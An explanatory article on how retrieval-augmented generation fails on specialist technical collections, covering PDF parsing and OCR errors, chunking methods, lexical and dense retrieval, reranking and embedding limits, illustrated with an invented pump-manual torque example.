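# Retrieval-augmented generation over specialist technical documents: how it fails, how retrieval precision is measured, and why it can answer wrongly with confidence

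## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what is different about technical collections

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a large language model, an AI system that writes text, and a searchable collection of documents. A search program first finds passages in the collection that bear on the question. The model then receives the question and those passages and writes an answer. Organisations use RAG when the answer is in text that the model was not trained on or that has changed since training, such as service manuals, regulations, case files, clinical papers and financial filings. Aircraft technicians, for example, spend 20 to 40 percent of their work time looking things up in manuals, according to research cited by Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*. Their own system for the 961-page Cessna 172 manual finds five candidate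 pages in about twelve seconds.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name and basic design of retrieval-augmented generation in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). A language model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, the numerical weights of the network. This store, called parametric memory, is hard to revise or extend, gives little insight into where an answer came from, and can lead to fluent inventions, called hallucinations. To fix these faults, Lewis and colleagues added a second store, an index of Wikipedia that people can read and edit.

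To show that this second store determined the answers, Lewis and colleagues built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, then asked about 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands in between. The system got most answers right when the index matched the year in question and very few when it did not. They presented this as an advantage because replacing the index updates the system without retraining, but it also means that an out-of-date index produces out-of-date answers.

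### From document to answer

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. An indexing program extracts the text from the files and splits it into chunks, which the system stores and retrieves as units. Lewis and colleagues used chunks of 100 words. Commercial services now use larger ones. The default in OpenAI's developer guide, *Retrieval*, is 800 tokens, or about 600 English words (a token is a word or part of a word). Under the same default, each chunk repeats the last 400 tokens of the previous one, so a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk usually appears whole in the next. Ganji (2026) estimates in *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* that a typical scientific paper becomes 10 to 30 chunks.

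An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (often more than a thousand) that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and looks for the nearest chunks. This is dense retrieval. In the 2020 system the probability of retrieving chunk $z$ for question $x$ was

$$p(z\mid x)\propto \exp\big(d(z)^{\top}q(x)\big)$$

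where $d(z)$ and $q(x)$ are the two embeddings. The product in the exponent grows as the embeddings line up. Computing it for every chunk gets slow in a large collection, so most big systems search approximately and examine only part of the index.

Lexical retrieval instead ranks chunks by the words they share with the question, usually giving rare words more weight. OpenAI illustrates the difference with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores highest on embeddings, while a sentence about eating a moon cake shares the most words and scores lowest. Lexical retrieval works better for exact codes. Anthropic's 2024 engineering post *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives the example query "Error code TS-999", for which dense retrieval may find text about error codes in general but miss the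 relevant one, while lexical retrieval matches the exact string. Many systems therefore run both and merge the rankings.

Some systems add a reranker, a second, slower model that processes the question together with each candidate chunk and reorders the candidates. Anthropic passed the top 150 chunks through a reranker and kept 20. The number of chunks kept is called k, and these chunks form the context, the retrieved text that goes to the language model with the question. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) points out that the language model plays no part in the search in this plain form. In agentic retrieval, the language model generates the search queries, processes the results and searches again.

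One detail of the original design has mostly dropped out of everyday practice. In one of their two versions, Lewis and colleagues computed the probability of an answer $y$ by considering each retrieved chunk separately and adding up the results:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

The first factor is the retriever's weight for the chunk, and the second is the probability that the language model assigns to the answer given that chunk. A chunk that matched the question poorly therefore had little influence on the answer. In the recipe that Anthropic describes, the system adds all k chunks to one prompt without weighting them, so any sorting of good evidence from bad has to happen while the model writes.

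### What sets technical collections apart

Wikipedia was an easy collection to start with because it has roughly one article per subject and one current version of each. Practitioners interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) reported that a basic system is easy to set up and gives good first results, but that real-world data is much harder to work with.

One reason is that technical texts come in editions. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, asked a standard system for the default value of a "bias" parameter in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. The parameter was not added until version 2.1. The system ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, behind later pages that all describe the parameter, because a version number barely changes the question's embedding. Old editions often can't be deleted, either. *Tasks over Application Manuals*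 (2026) indexes five annual editions of the US federal criminal code and of the federal sentencing guidelines together, and stores the year with each chunk so that a search can be limited to the right edition.

Near-identical records cause similar trouble within a single year. US company filings share boilerplate and table layouts, so retrieval confuses them (Choe, Kim and Jung, 2025, *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering*). Two companies' warnings about supply-chain disruption have close embeddings, and better ranking by meaning won't separate them because belonging to company X "is not a semantic property of a passage" (*Beyond Similarity Search*, 2026).

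Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, measured how much repetition such collections hold, using samples of three to four thousand chunks.

| Sample | Facts that also appear in another passage | Average similarity between passages |
|---|---|---|
| US company filings | 63.2% | 35.1% |
| US patents | 49.7% | 29.0% |
| US federal statutes | 25.1% | 40.7% |
| Wikipedia | 1.4% | 8.8% |

The two columns measure different problems. A fact that recurs in five filings does little harm to an answer, since any of the five can supply it. Passages that are similar in wording but different in substance are more dangerous. The statutes look worst in this respect because their passages are the most alike of the four samples, yet only a quarter of their facts recur.

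Technical text also depends on exact identifiers, because changing one character in a part number or clause number makes it refer to a different part or clause. A number in a table can't be interpreted without its row, column heading and unit, and a chunk boundary can separate it from all of them. Technicians often work from diagrams and tables, but the three earlier aircraft-maintenance systems that Ha and colleagues reviewed could retrieve only text.

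Technical documents also contain many cross-references. A program described in *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) extracted 197 from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 306 from the EU AI Act, and missed several dozen more in each. The 231 compliance questions in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026) needed an average of 3.65 references each, so a chunk that seems to settle such a question may hold only part of the rule. Maintenance jobs can require far more. Ha and colleagues cite a job on one connector in the Airbus A320's anti-skid system that called for 62 manual sections and 11 supplements. OpenAI's service returns ten chunks by default, which could not cover that job however they were ranked.

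Technical documents often use terms specific to one organisation. One aircraft maker's "washer" is another's "spacer", and general-purpose embedding models handle internal acronyms and code names poorly, according to *RAGSmith* (2025). *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (2025) distinguishes between two problems this can cause. The search may miss the relevant passage if the embedding model lacks the term, and even when the right passage is retrieved, the answer can be wrong if the language model lacks it.

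Finally, few people can judge the answers. Ha and colleagues had an AI model write 400 test questions with answers from the Cessna manual, and to check them they needed two specialists in maintenance research and two certified technicians with experience of that aircraft. Most readers would notice a wrong capital city but not a wrong torque value, which makes testing expensive and probably lets errors persist longer in use.

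### An invented example: the pump manual

In this invented example, a pump maker has published two editions of the service manual for one pump. The 2019 edition specifies 45 newton-metres (N·m) for the casing bolts. The 2024 edition, which replaces it, specifies 60 N·m. Both are in the collection, and a technician asks what torque to use. The right answer is 60 N·m, but an error at any stage can lead the system to answer 45 N·m.

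When the indexing program splits the files, it may separate the 2019 torque table from the title page, so that the chunk doesn't include the year. It may also fail to read the 2024 table, perhaps because that page is a scanned image, which leaves 45 as the only figure in the index. During the search, the two torque chunks have almost the same embedding, and the older one can rank first because of an incidental difference in wording, such as "housing screws" in the new edition where the old one has "casing bolts". If k is small, the 2024 chunk then isn't retrieved. A reranker may not help, because the question doesn't specify an edition and both chunks match it equally well. The model may then receive both figures and repeat the first, or receive neither and produce 45 from parametric memory, because the 2019 manual was on the web when the model's developer collected the training data.

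All of these paths can produce the same sentence, "Tighten the casing bolts to 45 N·m," and on most of them the system can cite a real manual page.

### Relevant or sufficient, faithful or correct, retrieved or remembered

A passage is relevant if a judge, under a stated rule, counts it as bearing on the question. This can be a weak condition. Under a loose rule, a chunk on how to inspect the casing bolts is relevant to the technician's question even though it doesn't give the torque. A retrieved passage like this, on the topic but without the answer, is a distractor. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a stricter condition, under which a question $Q$ with context $C$ has sufficient context if and only if there is some answer $A'$ that is plausible for $Q$ given the information in $C$.

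The definition does not require $A'$ to be true. Joren and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a live system has no reference answers to check against. The 2019 chunk alone is therefore sufficient context for "45 N·m". They add that a context with several plausible answers is sufficient only if it also contains enough information to distinguish between them. If neither chunk shows its year, adding the correct 2024 chunk to the 2019 one therefore makes the context insufficient, even though it now contains the correct figure.

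An answer is faithful if it agrees with the retrieved text, whether or not that text is right, and correct if it agrees with the facts. *FaithBench* (2024) gives an example in which the passage states that water has a smell, so the answer "water is odorless" is correct but unfaithful. The technician's "45 N·m", taken from the 2019 chunk, is faithful but incorrect. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had made the same distinction for machine-written summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). They separated statements that misrepresent the source from statements that add something absent from it, and found that some of the additions were true.

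The word "hallucination" now covers both kinds of failure, and researchers disagree about what it should include. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for output that is inconsistent with the input or the training data, so an outdated answer that matches its source does not count. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) makes it depend on what the evaluator has declared to be the truth and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An answer of "45 N·m" from the old manual is therefore not a hallucination under the first definition, but under the second it is one if the reference is the current manual rather than the retrieved page. A broad usage, which covers any statement presented as fact that is false or that the cited source does not support, would include it. Readers can't interpret a hallucination rate without knowing which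 definition the evaluator used.

The remaining distinction is whether an answer comes from the retrieved text or from the model's parametric memory. *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* treats any answer from prior knowledge instead of the context as a hallucination. Lewis and colleagues considered it a strength that their system could sometimes answer correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. In the pump example, memory is more reliable than the context if the model recalls 60 from a newer bulletin and the context holds only the 2019 chunk, but less reliable if the model recalls 45 and the context holds the 2024 chunk. The technician sees only a number and cannot tell whether it came from the retrieved text or from memory.

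A system can also abstain, or decline to answer because the evidence is too weak. Joren and colleagues describe an ideal model that answers correctly when the context and its own knowledge together suffice, and otherwise abstains or asks for more information. If the context contained two undated torque figures, such a model would ask the technician which edition applies.

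## Preparing the documents: what is lost when files are read and split

In the pump example, two of the possible errors could have happened before the technician asked anything. The indexing program may have separated the 2019 torque table from its date, or failed to read the 2024 table. Later stages can rarely repair such losses, because the search program and the language model usually work from the extracted text without opening the original file.

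### Reading the file

A PDF records where each character is on the page. It usually doesn't record which characters form a paragraph, a heading or a table row, so a program called a parser has to infer this from their positions (El Bachyr, Song and colleagues, *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering*, 2026). A scanned page is only an image, so the parser also needs optical character recognition (OCR) to turn it into characters.

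OCR can misread a digit with almost no effect on the usual accuracy measure, character error rate. This is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct text. One error on a 3,000-character page gives a rate of 0.03 percent, whether it is a typo in the introduction or a torque of 80 N·m instead of 60. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, lists similar errors from finance, such as 1,250.00 read as 12,500.00, a missing minus sign, or an amount moved from the debit column to the credit column.

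The test in *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores errors by their consequences. It deducts at least ten points out of 100 for an error that could mislead a reader, however long the page, and nothing for writing 1,250 as 1250. On one page, an OCR program from the company Mistral added a table of percentages that wasn't in the document. An older metric gave both this output and a correct one 98.6. The new metric gave the output with the added table 58.7 and the correct one 100.

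In a test of 44 parser and model configurations on 4,317 pages, the highest overall score was 90.1. The top-scoring configuration belongs to LlamaIndex, which built the test and set the penalties, so the ranking should be treated with some caution. The best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 85.7. Scores on charts ranged from 1.2 to 92.6, partly because several programs, on their default settings, describe a chart without extracting its data.

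OCR can lose meaning even when it reads every character correctly. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) shows a contract with "ninety (90)" days and a $5,000 daily penalty crossed out. The terms in force were sixty days and $2,000. OCR kept all the text but dropped the strikethrough lines, which left "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The language model failed to identify the valid terms and attributed the confusion to drafting errors.

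In documents where colour, underlining or strikethrough carries meaning, Sun and colleagues measured 82.9 percent OCR accuracy but only 52.8 percent correct answers. In watermarked documents, OCR accuracy was 80.5 percent but 90.2 percent of answers were correct, because the surrounding text often lets a model reconstruct a damaged word. A model is much less likely to reconstruct a damaged torque value, since nothing else in the sentence determines the number.

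### How much of the damage reaches the answer

To measure the effect on answers, researchers run the same system twice, once on hand-corrected text and once on a parser's output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *OCR Hinders RAG* with 8,498 questions and 8,561 pages from seven fields, including manuals, law and finance. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. The score was 36.1 on corrected text and 31.1 with the best of six OCR programs, a relative loss of 14 percent. Both scores are low partly because the study used small language models from 2024.

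The researchers then deliberately damaged page images and ran OCR on them. Severe damage cut most retrieval and answer scores by nearly half. Scores fell as consistently for dense retrieval, which matches text by meaning, as for lexical retrieval. Stray formatting did less harm and mainly affected questions about tables, formulas and charts. Text with fewer errors was again not reliably more useful. MinerU made fewer character errors than Marker, but the search recovered less of the evidence from MinerU's text (50.1 against 56.6 on the researchers' 100-point scale).

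Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, GPT-5, on 570 documents chosen for their difficulty. Accuracy was 89.76 percent on corrected text and 73.54 percent on OCR text, a gap of 16 points that would probably be smaller in an ordinary collection. Sun and colleagues also measured the effects on search and on answers separately. On very wide pages, such as project charts, the share of needed evidence that the search found and the accuracy of the answers both fell by about 22 points. Where formatting carried the meaning, the share of evidence found fell by only 11 points, but accuracy fell by 41. In many of those cases the system had found the right passage, but the passage no longer showed which words were valid.

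Giving GPT-5 images of the retrieved pages instead of their text raised its accuracy on those formatted documents from 40 to 52 percent, but lowered its accuracy across all documents from 73.54 to 52.92 percent. For that model, page images were therefore not a general substitute for good text extraction.

The choice of parser also affects systems that can search repeatedly. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues at the software company Databricks gave AI agents 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins and changed only the parser. Average accuracy was 50.4 percent with Databricks' own parser, 38.4 percent with the open-source Docling and 31.1 percent with a product from Unstructured. Unstructured's product was also the most expensive, at $2,670 for the collection against $178 for Databricks' parser. A company testing its own product may well choose a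 task that suits it, but even the two outside parsers differed by about seven points.

### A table without its header

Suppose the parser reads the 2024 pump manual perfectly. The manual contains the torque table below, preceded by an instruction to reduce all values by 20 percent if the threads are oiled.

| Fastener | Thread | Torque (N·m) |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing cover screws | M8 | 22 |
| Casing bolts | M12 | 60 |
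| Foot bolts | M16 | 140 |

The splitting program reaches its length limit after the first row, so the next chunk begins "Casing bolts M12 60 Foot bolts M16 140" and continues with the following section. This chunk contains the right number but not the unit, the word "torque" or the rule about oiled threads.

Without the word "torque", the chunk matches the technician's question less well in both lexical and dense retrieval. If the search finds it anyway, the language model has to supply the unit. If it writes 60 foot-pounds, the common American unit, the technician will apply about 81 N·m, 36 percent too much. If it correctly writes N·m, a technician working with oiled threads will still apply 60 N·m instead of the 48 the manual requires. Both answers can cite the correct page of the correct edition.

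Overlap between chunks helps only if it reaches back to the header, which it won't do in a table that runs over several pages. It is more reliable to repeat the header in every chunk that contains part of the table, or to turn each row into a complete statement such as "Casing bolts, M12: 60 N·m, dry threads, 2024 edition". For financial records, Lonkar proposes a stricter version that stores each value with its unit, sign, period and position on the page. It also keeps the printed characters separate from any interpretation of them, so a reviewer can see whether the OCR program or a later conversion caused an error.

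The format in which a table is stored also affects retrieval and answers. Zhang and colleagues found that tables were harder to retrieve in HTML, the markup language of web pages, than in the simpler Markdown notation. But Markdown can't represent merged cells, and language models that were given the right page answered worse from Markdown than from HTML. In *OfficeQA Pro*, which used much newer models, HTML was slightly better overall.

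### Ways of splitting

The simplest splitting method cuts the text after a fixed number of tokens. Other methods cut only at the end of a sentence. Recursive splitting tries paragraph breaks first, then smaller units when a paragraph is too long. Splitting by meaning compares the embeddings of neighbouring sentences and cuts where they differ by more than a set amount. A neural splitter uses a small trained model to mark changes of topic.

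El Bachyr and colleagues compared such methods on financial reports, with chunks of at most 512 tokens and a 25 percent overlap. They asked 150 questions about text and 116 about tables, and scored the search by mean reciprocal rank. This is the average, over all questions, of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct page, so the score for a question is 1/2 if the first correct page comes second.

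| Method | Chunks per page, roughly | Text questions | Table questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 2 | 0.647 | 0.806 |
| Sentence | 2 | 0.651 | 0.819 |
| Recursive | 2 | 0.640 | 0.797 |
| By meaning | 6 | 0.606 | 0.795 |
| Neural | 8 | 0.658 | 0.833 |

With so few questions, score differences of one or two hundredths could easily be due to chance. The neural splitter scored highest, but it produced about four times as many chunks as sentence splitting for very little gain.

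El Bachyr and colleagues recommend a 25 percent overlap because, with the neural splitter, it raised the score on text questions from 0.529 to 0.658. Their other results suggest the benefit depends on the splitter. Recursive splitting with the same parser scored 0.647 without overlap and 0.640 with it. Overlap seems to have compensated for cutting the text into very small pieces, and did not help with larger ones.

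This experiment also can't detect the fault in the torque table. A search counted as successful if any chunk from the right page came back, and the language model then received the whole page, including any header that the splitter had cut off. The index held only the 337 pages linked to a question, so the search had few wrong pages to choose from.

None of these methods splits at section headings, the obvious place to split a manual or a regulation. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) compares 36 methods across six subject areas and five embedding models. Methods that follow a document's structure or adapt to its content often did better than splitting at fixed lengths. Splitting by structure can also produce fewer chunks and faster searches. In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise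 Documents* (2026), it produced 911 chunks, compared with 4,014 for fixed lengths and 10,685 for splitting by meaning. The average search took 431, 510 and 846 milliseconds respectively.

However, fewer chunks means longer ones, and a single embedding represents a long chunk less precisely when it covers several subjects. For a service manual, splitting at headings still seems the safer default, because a condition or exception is usually in the same section as the value it limits. Very long sections need splitting again, and the program should copy the heading and any general conditions into each part.

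### Labels and written descriptions

An edition date often appears only on the cover or at the foot of each page. Sun and colleagues removed most headers and footers as layout noise, even from their hand-corrected reference text, so a parser could match that text perfectly and still lose "2024 edition" from every page. Doulcet and colleagues kept running heads and page numbers in their reference text, so a parser that drops them scores lower on their test.

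The usual remedy is to label every chunk with its document's title, edition and date, like the years in the index of US criminal code editions. The system must also include these labels in the text it gives the language model. Otherwise the model receives two undated torque figures, even though the database contains both dates.

In Anthropic's contextual retrieval (2024), a language model receives the whole document together with one chunk and writes a sentence or two that places the chunk in context, for example "From the 2024 service manual, table of tightening torques in N·m". The system puts this text in front of the chunk before it builds the dense and lexical indexes. In Anthropic's own tests, the share of relevant chunks missing from the top 20 fell from 5.7 to 3.7 percent with dense retrieval, and to 2.9 percent when lexical retrieval over the described chunks was added. These figures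 do not measure whether the generated answers were correct.

Later support is indirect. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues got the best balance of quality and cost when their agents combined file search with dense retrieval over chunks described in this way, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the descriptions.

*M-RAG* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having a language model write two texts for each piece of information, a short key for the search program to match and a fuller passage for the answering model to read. This addresses a trade-off in ordinary chunking, where small chunks are easier to match but break up the evidence, while large ones bring in irrelevant text. On questions about stories, scientific papers and linked encyclopedia articles, M-RAG matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary chunking, especially when the context had to be short. The risk for technical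 use is that the answering model reads a rewritten passage, so any number the first model miscopied will look like part of the source.

### Checking that the answer survived

If the answer is no longer in the index, no change to the search or the language model will bring it back. A developer can test for this before running any search. Muthyam (2026) ran such a test in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using 500 questions with known answers in Wikipedia paragraphs. After splitting the paragraphs without overlap and discarding very short leftover pieces, Muthyam checked whether each answer was still recoverable. At 80 tokens per chunk, 23 answers were lost. The losses fell to 14 at 100 tokens, 9 at 120 and 3 at 140. A developer who checked only the final answers would have blamed the retriever or the model for those 23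 failures.

Production systems use larger chunks, so they should lose fewer answers in this way. But technical answers are harder to preserve because they depend on more than one string. The damaged torque chunk still contains the figure "60", so a simple text match would pass it. Approximate matching can also miss damage. Zhang and colleagues counted a passage as undamaged if more than 95 percent of it survived in order, so a 100-character passage with one wrong digit would pass with 99 percent intact.

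A stricter check for the pump manual would start from the printed page and list everything the answer needs: 60, N·m, casing bolts, the 2024 edition and the rule about oiled threads. The developer looks for these items first in the extracted text and then in the finished chunks. If they are missing from the text, the parser is at fault. If they are in the text but no single chunk contains them all, the splitting is at fault, unless the system reliably retrieves the neighbouring chunks too. If one chunk contains them all, the developer gives that chunk directly to the language model with the question. If the model then answers correctly, the search probably caused the original failure.

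Labels that mark the right chunk under one splitting method cannot be used to score another method, because the chunk boundaries differ. *RAGit* (2026), an open-source testing tool, traces every retrieved chunk back to its source page, so the methods can be compared by page-level scores. These scores still need a stricter check alongside them, because a chunk that contains only half a table counts as a success if it comes from the right page.

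Test questions cover only a small part of a large collection. *M-RAG* includes a check that needs none. Each index record $m$ lists the set $p(m)$ of source paragraphs it came from, and for a document $D$ with $L$ paragraphs the coverage is

$$\mathrm{cov}(D)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{m} p(m)\right|}{L}$$

If coverage is too low, the program extracts the records again, then stores the original text of any paragraph that is still missing. This catches skipped paragraphs, but a record can still give the wrong torque even when coverage is 100 percent.

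## Searching the collection: why the right passage is missed or crowded out

Even if the 2024 torque table reaches the index intact, with its header and edition date, the search program still has to rank that chunk among the ten or so that go to the language model. It can fail because the chunk scores poorly against the question, or because too many other chunks score well.

### Lexical retrieval

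The standard formula for lexical retrieval is BM25, which Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A chunk earns points for each word of the question that it contains. A word is worth more if few chunks contain it. Repeating the word adds points, but each repetition adds less than the one before, and long chunks earn less per word because they contain more words of every kind. The score of chunk $D$ for question $q$ is

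$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,D)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

where $N$ is the number of chunks in the collection, $n_t$ the number that contain word $t$, $f_t$ the number of times $t$ occurs in this chunk, $|D|$ the chunk's length and $L$ the average length. The constant $k_1$ sets how soon repetition stops counting, and $b$ sets how much length matters. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, used 0.9 and 0.4.

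With those settings, in a collection of 10,000 chunks, a word found in 9,900 of them adds 0.01 points to the score of a chunk of average length. A word found in 50 chunks adds 5.3, and an error code found in only one adds 8.8. Ten occurrences of a word add only 1.7 times as much as one. Because rare terms score so much higher, BM25 works well for part numbers and clause numbers, provided the indexing program doesn't split them at the hyphens. New documents also become searchable almost at once, without a model having to embed them, and Ganji argues that lexical retrieval is enough for now for coding agents working from technical documentation.

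However, BM25 does not account for meaning. In the pump example, a 2024 chunk about "housing screws" scores nothing for "casing" or "bolts", so the 2019 chunk ranks higher. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, measured this weakness by replacing terms in a small test collection with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent, while that of Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 38.9 percent.

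### Dense retrieval

Dense retrieval usually compares embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Nearly all leading models produce embeddings of length 1, for which cosine similarity equals the dot product that Lewis and colleagues used in 2020.

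A good embedding model places "housing screws" close to "casing bolts", which solves the wording problem, but it also places "45 N·m" close to "60 N·m". In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions such as who owns over 15 percent of a company. Each question had two possible answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20 percent stake and a 5 percent stake. On average, the models ranked the right answer first 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They did best on decimals such as 0.8, at 62 percent, and no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers.

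This test is hard because the model has to compare two quantities, not just recognise one. BM25 couldn't pass it either, since neither 20 nor 5 appears in the question, but it can match a figure that the question quotes exactly.

Approximate search in a large index can also miss a chunk. A common type of index sorts the embeddings into clusters beforehand, and the program searches only the clusters nearest to the question. Ganji gives an example with 10 million chunks in 65,536 clusters, of which the program searches 32. If the clusters are of similar size, it examines about 4,900 chunks, or one in 2,000. It can't return a chunk from any other cluster, even if that chunk's embedding is the closest to the question. Searching more clusters reduces the risk but takes longer.

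### Negation and contradictory copies

"Casing bolts may be reused" and "casing bolts may not be reused" have the same subject and almost all the same words, so neither method separates them well. NevIR tests this problem with pairs of documents that differ only in a negation. Each pair has two questions, one for each document, and a search program passes a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both questions. Random ordering would pass 25 percent of pairs.

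van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, found that TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25, passed 2 percent. Embedding models passed between 6.5 and 39 percent. Scores below 25 percent don't mean that these programs do worse than guess on each question. A program that ignores the word "not" puts the same document first for both questions, so it gets one right and one wrong and fails the pair. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones probably do better.

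Training on such pairs helps, but it can make ordinary search worse. One embedding model improved from 11 to 50 percent, but it began to favour passages about other well-known people when a query named a person.

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tests for the same weakness in whole collections. It adds documents in which a language model has reversed some of the facts, then measures what share of the points needed for a full answer still appears in the first 20 results. Across six collections, that share fell by 5 to 23 percentage points with BM25 and by 7 to 27 points with two embedding models. A superseded manual has much the same effect on a search, because it takes up places in the results by covering the same subject in the same words as the current edition, yet gives a different value for the figure the user needs.

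### Merging and reranking

A system that runs both searches can't simply add their scores, because BM25 has no fixed maximum and the cosine never exceeds 1. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher published in 2009, uses only the positions:

$$\mathrm{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{c+\mathrm{rank}_r(d)}$$

The sum runs over the rankings in which chunk $d$ appears, and $c$ is usually 60.

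The formula favours chunks that appear in both rankings, even when they aren't near the top of either. Suppose the only chunk with the right error code comes first in the lexical ranking and doesn't appear in the dense one. It scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A general chunk about error codes that comes 50th in both scores 2/110, or 0.0182, so it ranks higher. Where exact codes matter, it seems safer to reserve a few places for the top lexical results.

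A reranker processes the question and a chunk together, so it can connect "not" with the word it negates. The best conventional reranker passed 65 percent of pairs on NevIR, and the best language model used as a reranker, OpenAI's o3-mini, passed 77 percent. Van den Elsen and colleagues note that the language models need much more computation, which limits them to the last stage of a search.

A reranker can only reorder what the first search found, and it may still favour the wrong edition of a document. In *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026) reranked 30 candidates from a collection of road-building documents and kept ten. The share of faithful answers fell by 5 to 7 points because the reranker moved up chunks on the right topic but from the wrong year or version. The same reranker raised the share by 8 to 11 points on a mixed collection of public texts,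 where editions mattered less.

### The limit on a single embedding

Dense retrieval also has a mathematical limit. An embedding with $d$ numbers can bring only so many different sets of documents to the top of a ranking. Weller and colleagues consider a collection of $n$ documents in which every possible set of $k$ documents is the right result for some question. They require each document in the set to score at least $2\gamma$ higher than every document outside it, so that small disturbances don't change the result. Then

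$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad d\ge\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof starts with two questions that have different right sets. Some document $i$ is only in the first set and some document $j$ only in the second, so $i$ must score at least $2\gamma$ above $j$ for the first question and at least $2\gamma$ below it for the second. This requires the two questions' embeddings to be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the embeddings therefore don't overlap, and they all lie inside one ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Comparing volumes gives an upper limit on how many questions with different right sets can fit.

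For a million documents and $\gamma=0.1$, the formula requires at least 12 numbers per embedding for a search to be able to return any pair of documents, 52 for any set of ten, 425 for any set of 100 and 3,296 for any set of 1,000. Embeddings used in large-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

Most technical questions need only a few chunks, so this limit seldom matters for them. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) showed that an embedding needs a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ to return every set of $k$ documents with the widest possible gap in scores, and that this many is enough. A collection a thousand times larger therefore needs only modestly larger embeddings. They also found that the widest possible gap, $\gamma$, is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, or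 0.05 for sets of 100, so the figures of 425 and 3,296 describe a separation that no embedding of any size could achieve.

Real embedding models fail long before they reach the mathematical limit. Weller and colleagues demonstrated this with LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short descriptions of what invented people like. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two descriptions contain the answer. The right answers all come from a group of 46 people, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair of them. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20 percent of the right descriptions in their first 100 results, while BM25 found almost all of them.

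The size of the embeddings can't explain this result. Weller and colleagues also found that 12 numbers per embedding are enough for the 46 descriptions if a program can set the numbers freely. Wikum and colleagues took 20 test collections, left the document embeddings unchanged, and used the known answers to calculate the best possible query embedding for each question. In nearly all the collections, this ideal embedding found at least 95 percent of the right documents. Actual models, even after extra training, rarely found more than 50 percent. The comparison is uneven because the ideal embedding was calculated from the answers, but it does show that the document embeddings allowed the right documents to be found and that the models produced the wrong query embeddings.

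Extra training didn't carry over to new questions either. One single-embedding model learned LIMIT's training questions perfectly but found only 6.8 percent of the right descriptions for questions it hadn't seen. After the same kind of training, a multi-vector model found 99.8 percent. A multi-vector model keeps a separate embedding for each token, matches each token in the question with the closest one in the chunk, and adds up the similarity scores. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved that for some search tasks a single embedding would have to be exponentially large, while a set of embeddings of moderate total size is enough. However, storing an embedding for every token makes the index much bigger.

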